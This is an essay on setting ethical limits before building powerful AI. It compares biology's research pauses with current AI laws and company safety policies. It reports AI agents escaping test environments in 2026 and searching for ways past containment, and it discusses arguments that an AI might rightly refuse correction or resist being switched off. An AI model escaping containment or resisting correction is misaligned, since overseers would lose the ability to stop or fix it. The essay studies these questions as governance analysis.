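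Lazar takes the charge of technological determinism more seriously. Determinists predict a technology's effects from its internal properties alone, ignoring the surrounding society. People made this mistake when they predicted that the internet would inevitably trap everyone among those who share their opinions. Lazar thinks much of the literature on AI and extinction contains the same mistake. Instead of making overall predictions, he proposes looking for features that make particular harms or benefits more likely in a given setting. For example, if a few large platforms dominate the economy, AI agents that act for users will tend to concentrate power further. Knowing this, people could design agents that answer to the user instead of the platform.

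This works only within what Lazar calls the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about today's AI and society. Agents built on language models are clearly within it. He is less sure about transformative AI, which he defines as AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has unprecedented abilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He compares asking what unlimited scientific progress would bring to predicting the results of giving someone infinite wishes. Speculation that far ahead seldom supports any particular action, and better evidence usually makes it redundant.

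Lazar nevertheless suspects that transformative AI lies within the horizon. He thinks there is a real chance that it will arrive within a decade. If so, it will probably resemble current systems, come from the same companies, and enter a society much like the present one. He suggests three ways to study it:

- **Test a developer's own aims.** A company that wants to build a safe superintelligence should be able to explain how the public would control it. Even a safe system could damage democracy if people came to depend on it for every decision.
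- **Find the assumptions that would fail.** Moral and political theories assume that people are roughly equal in ability and vulnerable to one another. A software agent that could copy itself or merge with another would not fit them.
- **Build a new theory for that world.** This is the riskiest option. Lazar recommends explaining step by step how the present society might change, instead of simply imagining the result.

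He expects transformative AI to come from systems like today's and to arrive while the world still looks much as it does now. For anyone who disagrees, he says, anticipatory ethics for transformative AI is neither feasible nor urgent.

That last step seems wrong for loss of control. If an AI is so unfamiliar that nobody can predict what it would do, its builders have less reason to believe they could stop it. Their ignorance makes it harder to write a long list of harms to avoid, but it strengthens the case for requiring them to show that they would stay in control.

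The break-ins of July 2026 suggest that foresight has limits. Wiener had described the general danger in 1960, but his warning did not help OpenAI's leaders recognise its early signs in this case.

### Leaving the answer to a better process

If people cannot foresee the right answers, they might choose a process that will find them. Bostrom explored this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he described work on the values of future AI as "philosophy with a deadline". Some philosophical answers are worth much more if they come before superintelligence does. He suggested that philosophers leave many of the eternal questions to their more competent successors and work on making sure those successors exist.

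Bostrom's proposal for values is indirect normativity. Designers would specify a process for working out what is good, rather than the answer, and let the AI do much of the thinking. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. He saw that this might go badly for humanity, for instance if the right act were to convert all matter, including people, into the greatest possible quantity of pleasure. In a milder version, the AI would choose, from the morally permissible acts, the one that better-informed people would prefer.

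This approach is attractive because designers would not lock in today's moral mistakes. Gabriel similarly warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal. For example, a 17th-century designer who gave an AI his own values might well have made it accept slavery.

But the designers would still have to make moral choices about whose wishes count, how far to extrapolate them, and what to do if better-informed people still disagreed. It would also be hard to check the result. If the AI reported that people would, on reflection, want something that horrifies them now, this might be moral progress or a programming error. Bostrom discussed letting people review the AI's plans before it carried them out, which would help only if they could stop it. Without that power, the designers would have to get the process right the first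 time. Indirect normativity therefore does not remove the need for control, except for someone with extraordinary confidence in the programming.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that people do the reflecting, in a "long reflection" during which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. Ordinary life would go on during this period, which Ord suggests in *The Precipice* (2020) could take centuries or more, a short time compared with how long humanity might last.

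Ord puts safety before the long reflection, so people now need to settle how to survive with their options open. The long reflection is therefore not a plan to settle ethics before building AI, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. Some also expect powerful AI to help with the reflection, which brings back the circularity in Spiegel's proposal. Gabriel is open-minded about what such help might achieve but doubts that it would end disagreement, because people who found the truth would still have to convince everyone else.

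The economist Robin Hanson objects that small choices continually add up to irreversible changes. Preventing this for centuries would take something close to a world government, far more intrusive than one that only prevented disasters. This objection is strong against a reflection in which nothing important may change, but weaker against a modest version that forbids only a few drastic acts, such as permanently handing control to a machine. Techno-moral change is another difficulty because people's values would drift during the reflection, and whoever ran the schools and the media could influence the outcome.

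### A limit that most views could share

If a full theory is out of reach and a long list is unreliable, people might agree on one short rule against building anything that cannot be stopped or corrected. This constraint is thin because it specifies very little about what is good. Gabriel would call it a minimalist aim, because it is meant to avoid unsafe outcomes rather than achieve the best ones.

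People with very different moral views have reasons to support keeping powerful AI correctable. A utilitarian can support it because mistakes about happiness could otherwise last forever, and a defender of rights because nobody consented to a machine beyond everyone's control. Many religious believers would not want a company's values to become permanent. Each also has reason to fear that someone with the wrong values will build the machine, and being able to correct it gives all of them some protection, even if they disagree about what the correction should be.

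This agreement is narrower than it looks, however. Nearly everyone would prefer a machine that people can stop to one that is otherwise identical. A precedence constraint requires them to go on preferring it when it means losing large benefits, and several views would then reject the rule:

- **Consequentialists who expect large benefits from AI.** On some of Bostrom's figures, people now alive do better by accepting a considerable risk than by waiting. Someone who trusts such figures would treat the thin constraint as a useful rule of thumb and break it when the numbers favoured launching.
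- **Contractualists who judge by each person's prospects.** They may think that a dying patient has a stronger complaint against delay than anyone has against the risk.
- **People who would welcome successors to humanity.** In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines that would inherit the Earth as humanity's descendants. Someone who shares that hope has no reason to keep such machines under human control permanently.
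- **People who think that AI could be a moral person.** Lazar considers this possible. If it happened, a system that its owner could switch off or rewrite at will would be in much the same position as a slave.
- **People who think that good character matters more than control.** *Moral machines* (2020) argues that highly advanced AI can be assured to be safe only if it has something like virtue. A virtuous machine might refuse correction by a wicked owner, and some people would want it to refuse.

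The disagreement with the first two groups is mainly about how to weigh benefits against risk, and rewording the rule won't remove it. The others may be able to accept the rule for now. Someone who hopes for worthy successors should want to know that they are worthy before giving up the power to stop them. Nobody can yet verify that a machine is virtuous, and a virtuous machine would presumably understand why people wanted an off switch until then.

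The argument from moral personhood is harder to answer. One reply is that people should not build artificial persons until they know how to treat them, which would make the limit stricter. Another is that stopping software need not be like killing, since its operators could save it and restart it. That may justify switching it off, but not correcting it, which could mean changing its values without its consent. People might keep the old words but have to decide again what those words mean, as with the ventilator.

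It also matters who can correct an AI. An AI can refuse to help a dictator and still let people switch it off, so the power to stop it is fairly safe to share widely. But a dictator who can retrain the AI can make it stop refusing. People who fear tyranny more than rogue machines could therefore accept "stopped" but reject "corrected", unless several independent bodies had to approve each change.

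Even "stopped" needs a definition. When a developer publishes the complete files of a model, users can switch off their own copies, but nobody can recall them all. A strict reading of the thin constraint would forbid publishing a powerful model in this way, and supporters of open software would object. A looser reading would allow publication, but the constraint would then lose much of its purpose. The definition would also have to cover how quickly people must be able to stop a system and how much damage stopping it may do.

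Adopting the thin constraint now and leaving every other moral question until later would require separating the technical work from the moral work, and Gabriel doubts that they separate neatly. Developers often train AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. That resembles consequentialism, so it may be easier to train such a system to pursue the greatest total good than to respect people's rights. If he is right, engineers who put off the moral questions may already have made some answers much harder to build in through their choice of methods. Retraining might not fix this, and people might have to replace the system, which they could do only if they had kept the ability to stop it.

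## What happened when other sciences set limits first?

Biologists have several times held back research before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Their limits covered gene splicing in the 1970s, heritable human gene editing, experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody can make yet. The four-part test gives these results:

| | What did the limit bar? | Why did that outrank the benefits? | Whom did it bind? | What would lift it? |
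|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing (1974) | Two kinds of experiment | They might create new diseases | Scientists everywhere, by request | A conference to assess the risks |
| Heritable gene editing (2015) | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Descendants would inherit any mistake | Doctors and scientists everywhere, by request | Proof of safety and broad agreement in society |
| Virus experiments (2014) | US funding for work that could make three kinds of virus more dangerous | An accident could start a pandemic | Researchers who took federal money | A new review policy |
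| Mirror life (2024) | Making mirror bacteria, or trying to | Infections might be unstoppable | Scientists and funders, by request | Compelling evidence of safety |

Only the virus pause was backed by money from the start. The others began as appeals, and their success depended on who followed them and what governments did next.

### Gene splicing and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. Bacteria given a human gene this way can make insulin. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, because the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed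 that part of the work. According to the magazine Distillations, his student Janet Mertz had not wanted to create a monster that killed a million people.

New methods soon made splicing much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone complied.

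In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. They voted to resume most of the work with safeguards, and only four or five people voted no. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted no because he now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* matched four levels of risk to four levels of containment. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The scientists also planned to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They expected the rules to be too strict at first and planned to adjust them as they learned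 more.

The day after the conference ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The full NIH guidelines, issued in 1976, were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Some experiments required bacteria so weak that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

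The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most of the industry complied voluntarily. Several bills in Congress would have gone further, but none passed.

Compliance was good but not perfect. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan describes the breach as inadvertent. The team destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, but its leaders did not mention the breach when they announced their success in May.

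By 1978 officials had decided that the guidelines were stricter than necessary. In 1981 they exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years, with no documented harm to public health.

Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, argues that people should judge the decision to pause by what the scientists knew in 1975. That is fair, though he was defending a policy he had helped to make. He also points out that only the suspect experiments could show whether the danger was real. The scientists dealt with this by working in stages, running safer versions of the experiments first, in containment.

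### Did Asilomar leave out the ethics?

Critics complain that Asilomar dealt only with safety. The conference did not take up biological weapons, gene therapy or genetically modified food. Berg chose the guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation in the decision, but the attendees did not formally discuss it.

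Berg answers that those other uses were still far off, while scientists were already planning the risky experiments. He expected people to deal with the wider questions as they became "imminent and estimable". The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports that the consensus at a reunion 25 years later was that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately limited it to safety.

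Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, thinks this success had a downside. In an extract posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, he argues that letting scientists govern themselves protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. It is hard to say how much of today's distrust goes back to 1975, but the conference did not settle the matter for the public, and angry disputes over the research soon broke out in several American towns.

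The scientists could not avoid ethics altogether, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. At an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. Watson replied that the dead might have nothing to do with the research. Asilomar did not settle this dispute about imposing risk without consent, and didn't have to, because containment let most of the work continue at a risk that both men could probably accept. Safety rules can stand in for moral agreement when precautions require little sacrifice, but less well when they mean giving up most of the benefit.

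### Heritable gene editing

Doctors can edit genes in a patient's blood cells without affecting the patient's children, but if they edit an embryo, the child may pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015, after new tools had made editing much easier, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington.

The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research on embryos and treatments whose genetic changes patients could not pass on to their children. It called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. These conditions for lifting the limit included the moral question that Asilomar had left out.

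But the statement did not specify how broad the consensus must be or require anyone to measure it. A strict reader could therefore argue that humanity will never reach it, while someone impatient to proceed could cite a favourable opinion poll as proof of it. The organisers also acknowledged that each country regulates its own laboratories. In 2017 a report from the US academies set out strict criteria for possible trials, but broad consensus was not one of them.

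In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had reliable ways to prevent infection in such cases. A third child was born the following year. His experiment clearly failed both the safety condition and the moral one.

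The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) cited the 2015 position. The summit's organisers condemned He's work but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Some scientists disagreed, and in March 2019, 18 of them, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium of a fixed length, after which each country would decide for itself. A third summit, in 2023, found heritable editing still unacceptable, and in 2025 three gene-therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium.

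A court in Shenzhen, China, sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Nobody is publicly known to have repeated the experiment, though a secret attempt might not have come to light, and He revealed his own. The limit failed within three years when it relied on scientists' consciences, and it seems to have held better since China began enforcing it in court.

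A criminal ban can also cover cases that lawmakers did not foresee. Cook-Deegan, writing in the 1990s, compared German law, which made heritable changes a crime, with the American rule that a federal committee would not "at present" consider them. He described a proposed treatment that would let women with a mitochondrial disease, which mothers pass on through the egg, have healthy children of their own. The American committee could allow it by changing its policy, but Germany would need a new law. Britain legalised a treatment of this kind in 2015. The words "at present" leave room for a change in the American policy but don't specify what would justify one.

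### The pause on virus research

Some virologists alter dangerous viruses to learn how they might cause a pandemic, work often called gain-of-function research. In October 2014, after several safety failures at American government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air. It also asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH soon let some projects resume.

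The pause ended in December 2017, when a new policy required officials to review such projects before funding them. Reviewers had to judge whether a project was ethically justifiable, whether its benefits justified its risks, and whether a safer method would do. The government had also commissioned an ethical analysis during the pause. Ethics had a more formal role than it did at Asilomar, but the policy left reviewers to decide in each case how much pandemic risk a likely benefit could justify, which was the hardest judgement.

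The pause held for the federally funded work that officials thought it covered, but people disagreed about which work that was. The NIH and its critics still dispute whether it covered coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that the agency partly funded. The pause did not apply to laboratories funded privately or by other governments.

American policy on fertility research had shown the same weakness earlier. From about 1980, the government could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation without approval from an ethics board, and it then let the board lapse. Researchers could no longer meet the condition for funding, however good their proposals were. Private clinics continued the research. Cook-Deegan concludes that by refusing to pay for the research, the government lost the ability to control or even monitor it.

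The policy on viruses has changed repeatedly. Officials issued a broader version in 2024, to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until it was ready. His officials missed the 120-day deadline for replacing it. These limits have changed at least partly with politics, whereas Asilomar's loosened as scientists learned more.

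### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed parts, and natural DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules with the opposite handedness. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but not a living mirror cell.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants while their immune systems largely failed to recognise it. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either. The scientists thought nobody could make one for at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe. Some of the 38 had been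 working towards mirror cells themselves.

Of the four cases, this one is the most similar to the argument about loss of control. The harm might be irreversible, nobody has seen it happen, and the call for limits came before the technology existed. The release condition looks impossible to meet without building the organism, but scientists can learn much from its parts. For example, they can test whether immune cells respond to mirror proteins without making anything that reproduces.

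People also give up very little by accepting the limit. Mirror molecules might become drugs that the body breaks down slowly, and chemists can make them without a mirror cell. The scientists therefore needed little moral agreement beyond a shared wish to avoid catastrophe.

Deciding where the work should stop has been harder. A mirror ribosome, the cell machinery that would assemble mirror proteins, could help drug makers, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology, including mirror life. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* wrote that the international community still had no plan for mirror life. Nobody is known to have broken the limit, but it has hardly been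 tested, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium.

### Freedom of inquiry

Fredrickson calls scientists' belief in governing their own research the central theme of the recombinant DNA controversy. They hold this belief partly because nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will prove useful, and partly because powerful people who decide what others may study have often decided badly. *Atomist or Holist?* (Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli, 2022) describes AI researchers who want to keep science free of moral judgements and cite the Church's treatment of Galileo and the influence of Marxist philosophy on Soviet science. These researchers also worry that strict ethics rules could create "black market" research, hidden from ethicists.

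These are good reasons not to forbid a question or punish a conclusion, but they are weaker against rules about dangerous procedures. Galileo's telescope did not endanger anyone in Rome. Most scientists accept that they may not experiment on people without consent, even though this rule prevents them from learning some things. The 1974 pause stopped certain experiments, but anyone could still discuss them, criticise the pause and publish other work. If people have a right not to be exposed to serious risk, curiosity does not override it.

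Publication is harder to classify. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two research teams to leave out details of how they had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but it accepted publication of revised papers a few months later. The details were scientific knowledge and possibly also instructions for a weapon. The distinction is even less clear with AI, because a model's files can be both a scientific result and a working machine. Anyone who wants to stop a developer from publishing those files should have to show a serious danger, and a greater one than they would need to show to stop a risky training run.

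### The chess program Fruit

Early restrictions might also kill ideas that would have become useful later. Greene and colleagues present this argument on behalf of sceptical researchers, using the example of Fruit, a chess program whose code became public in 2004. They say Fruit was much weaker than the best human players, but other programmers improved on its ideas. This led to programs such as Stockfish, which people can almost never beat and top players now use for training. If someone had demanded that Fruit be excellent before its release, those ideas might have spread much later or not at all.

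This works for chess because a bad chess program only loses games, and anyone can study the losses and write a better version. Much AI research is similar, so requiring every prototype to meet a full set of ethical standards would probably do more harm than good. But some research is dangerous in itself. A flawed mirror bacterium or an AI that escaped human control might leave no one able to build a better version. Openness made Fruit so useful, but a dangerous program released openly would be impossible to recall.

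Greene and colleagues add that ideas developed for one use can work in another. Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text and then found that it also worked well for images. A restriction on one use can therefore block others that nobody has thought of. But dangerous abilities can also appear unexpectedly, so the spread of ideas is a reason to keep limits narrow and revise them often, rather than to have none.

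Gene splicing is a fairly good test of the argument because the field was restricted early. Some harmless experiments had to wait or move to scarce secure laboratories, but the field survived. The restrictions even encouraged useful work on weakened bacteria. It helped that they covered particular experiments and that the NIH began to loosen them after two years.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

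When the scientists met at Asilomar, recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Most of them were publicly funded and had little to lose financially from a short delay. That soon changed, and disputes over patents and commerce arose before the end of the 1970s (Yi, 2025). Berg himself doubts that the Asilomar model would work for questions caught up in economic interests and deep moral conflict. AI involves both, and its developers already compete for customers.

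AI should be easier to limit than gene splicing was in one respect. Very few companies can train the most advanced models, far fewer than the laboratories that could splice genes in 1975, so a small group could reach an agreement. But their agreement would not cover the many people who can modify a model once its files are public.

Secrecy also works differently in AI. Academic scientists earn their reputations by publishing, so Fredrickson thinks they can usually be counted on to announce a discovery. An AI company can profit from a model that outsiders never see. The data centres needed for the largest training runs are hard to hide, but a company can much more easily hide what it is training in them, and how safely. The public learned about the internal model behind most of the July 2026 break-ins only because of the attack.

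The greatest technical difference between biology and AI is probably containment. Biologists could weaken a bacterium, count how many survived and set a standard of one survivor in 100 million. AI agents, unlike bacteria, have searched for ways past the barriers around them, and nobody has a comparable figure for how often a more capable system would succeed.

The NIH could turn Asilomar's recommendations into rules because it funded most of the research, much as SPICE's funder could delay the balloon test. AI companies mostly pay for their own training runs, so a request that they wait would need legal backing much sooner than Asilomar's did.

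## Do AI laws and company commitments put ethics first?

Some of that legal backing now exists, but most of it takes effect only when a company releases a model. The table applies the four questions to the main rules, pledges and proposals as of December 2026. It covers the European Union's AI Act, China's ethics review of AI research, the Statement on Superintelligence (a public call for a ban), the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, a law that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, and an accord that six companies signed with President Trump.

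| | What does it bar? | Why does that outrank the benefits? | Whom does it bind? | What would lift it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's list of bans | Selling or using AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring | These uses violate basic rights | Sellers and users in the EU | A change in the law |
| China's ethics review | Starting ethically risky AI research without approval | It may not, since reviewers weigh risks against benefits | Institutions in China | A committee's approval |
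| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | It might escape control or end humanity | Nobody yet | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Training or releasing models without matching safeguards | A catastrophe might follow | Anthropic | Adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Starting or continuing certain advanced training runs | AI agents might do serious harm during training | OpenAI | A safety case that no senior reviewer vetoes |
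| Anthropic chief's proposed law | Training, using or releasing models that fail safety standards | Safety work needs time to catch up | Leading AI companies, if Congress agrees | Meeting the standards |
| White House accord | Nothing | Does not arise | Six companies, voluntarily | Does not arise |

### What the law requires before release

The EU's bans are the firmest limits in the table. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to treat people badly because of a score for their social behaviour, or to build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. A company cannot defend either practice by showing it is useful. A few bans have exceptions. For example, police may sometimes use live face recognition in public to look for a kidnapped child.

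But the list does not include building a system that people might be unable to stop. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Without some such exemption, a university might need legal advice for every prototype.

Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. An official code of practice counts loss of control among these risks and asks companies to start assessing them during development. But the duties apply to companies that put a model on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a model generally does not count as marketed if its developer uses it only for internal processes that do not affect anyone's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service to others. The internal model behind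 most of the July 2026 break-ins would probably have fallen outside these rules, at least before its first attack.

Companies draw a similar line when they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company follows the EU Act and a Californian law on advanced AI. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessment to models it has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight.

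China's rules start earlier. "Ethics first" (伦理先行) heads the list of requirements in a 2022 Communist Party and government policy document on science ethics. The phrase means that institutions should prevent problems at the source and apply ethical requirements throughout research and development. The same passage calls for science and its ethics to develop in coordination, so the slogan is closer to developing ethics alongside science than to settling ethical limits first. *China’s trial guideline on AI ethics contribution to world*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, likewise rejects the idea that innovation and ethics are an either-or choice.

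A draft of detailed rules for AI followed in 2025. The rules are now final, although officially still a trial. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments* dates their adoption to 20 March 2026, and the government announced them on 3 April. In May, the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected provinces to work out how to apply them, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

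Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the rules. They require universities, companies and other institutions to set up an ethics committee or use an outside review centre. Before a risky project starts, its leader submits the technical plan, data sources, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It then checks approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

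Reviewers must ask whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation, and whether the project's risks are "reasonably balanced against its benefits". The rules do not rank control above the other criteria, so a large enough benefit could get a dangerous project approved. The precedence constraint is only that a review must come before the work starts, and dangerous work can start if it passes.

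The committee also usually belongs to the institution whose work it reviews. Outside experts must check the committee's decision for three kinds of project: systems that closely combine people and machines, systems that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. The list does not specifically name training a very capable model. Such training might count as work on a system that can sway opinion, but developers may skip the expert check if the product already needs a government registration or approval that covers ethics. A chatbot needs that registration or approval when its developer offers it to the public, so the outside check shifts closer to release.

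A power to stop research can also serve political ends. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2025 draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. One of the draft's stated aims is to protect the "Communist Party-led social order". Scientists who defend free inquiry would see this as a good reason to keep such powers narrow.

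### Two conditions for superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence comes closest to the pure precedence claim. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also organised the open letter of March 2023, published it in October 2025. Signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

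The first condition deals with the danger and the second with consent, so a company could not get the ban lifted by passing safety tests alone. This fits Hansson's view that exposing people to risk requires more than a low probability of harm. But like the 2015 position on heritable gene editing, the statement does not specify how to measure consensus or public support, or whether people in every country count. Both someone who wanted a permanent ban and someone who expected to lift it in five years could sign the statement.

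It is also hard to know when the ban would apply. A developer cannot be sure before a training run whether the result will be superintelligent, so a government would have to base the limit on something it can measure before or during the run.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way to do this on 30 November 2026. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, they want society to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to relax the limits as safety methods improve. Before its models crossed each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

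The proposal would base its thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity is convenient because developers can track it during training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits, so the proposal has a fairly clear release condition but does not yet bind anyone.

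### What the companies promised

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. The policy set safety levels modelled on those biologists use for dangerous microbes, and Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. This was a real precedence constraint, but it bound only Anthropic, which also decided for itself when it had met the condition.

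Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. A limit like this stops applying when rivals are close behind, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception. AiNews quotes a clause from the 2025 version of its safety policy that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company could defend its clause by arguing that stopping alone might achieve little. That may be true, but such clauses make the strength of the limits depend on the least careful competitor.

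In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. No court could enforce the accord, and nobody has to delay anything under it. Auditors might still matter later, because a government can't enforce a limit unless somebody knows what the companies are doing.

### From release to training

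For years OpenAI put its main limit at deployment too. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. The framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, but only at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI had not classed any model as Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

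In August the company moved its limits to an earlier stage of development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while staff trained smaller models, tested safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". The post did not specify how much evidence would be enough. It reported that monitoring the models, one of the new precautions, takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as running them.

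OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning again in September after an agent in training reached a public chatbot. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI resumed it on 1 October with extra safeguards. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and will continue to do so until safeguards improve.

Between those dates, OpenAI published the strictest of its limits in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September. It wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

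*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews training runs. After the training team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the documents, and any one of these leaders can veto the run. The run stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a new flaw that undermines the safety case, OpenAI is supposed to be ready to pause every affected run.

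Letting a single veto stop a training run is a strong rule, because the chief scientist cannot overrule a worried head of safety. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to do the run. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since each jump in ability makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) partly filled that gap in November by describing one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

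A limit before training is harder to apply than a limit before release, because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. A safety case for a training run has to rely on the barriers around the model and on tests of smaller models, whose results may not carry over. Even so, a check at release would have come too late to prevent the July break-ins.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would apply at several points. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked companies to admit independent evaluators, democratic governments to work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and sets out five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI.

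Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

1. Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release.
2. A government agency or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access close to an employee's.
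4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Models would have to meet safety standards that rise with their abilities, and the authorities could block training or deployment of those that did not.

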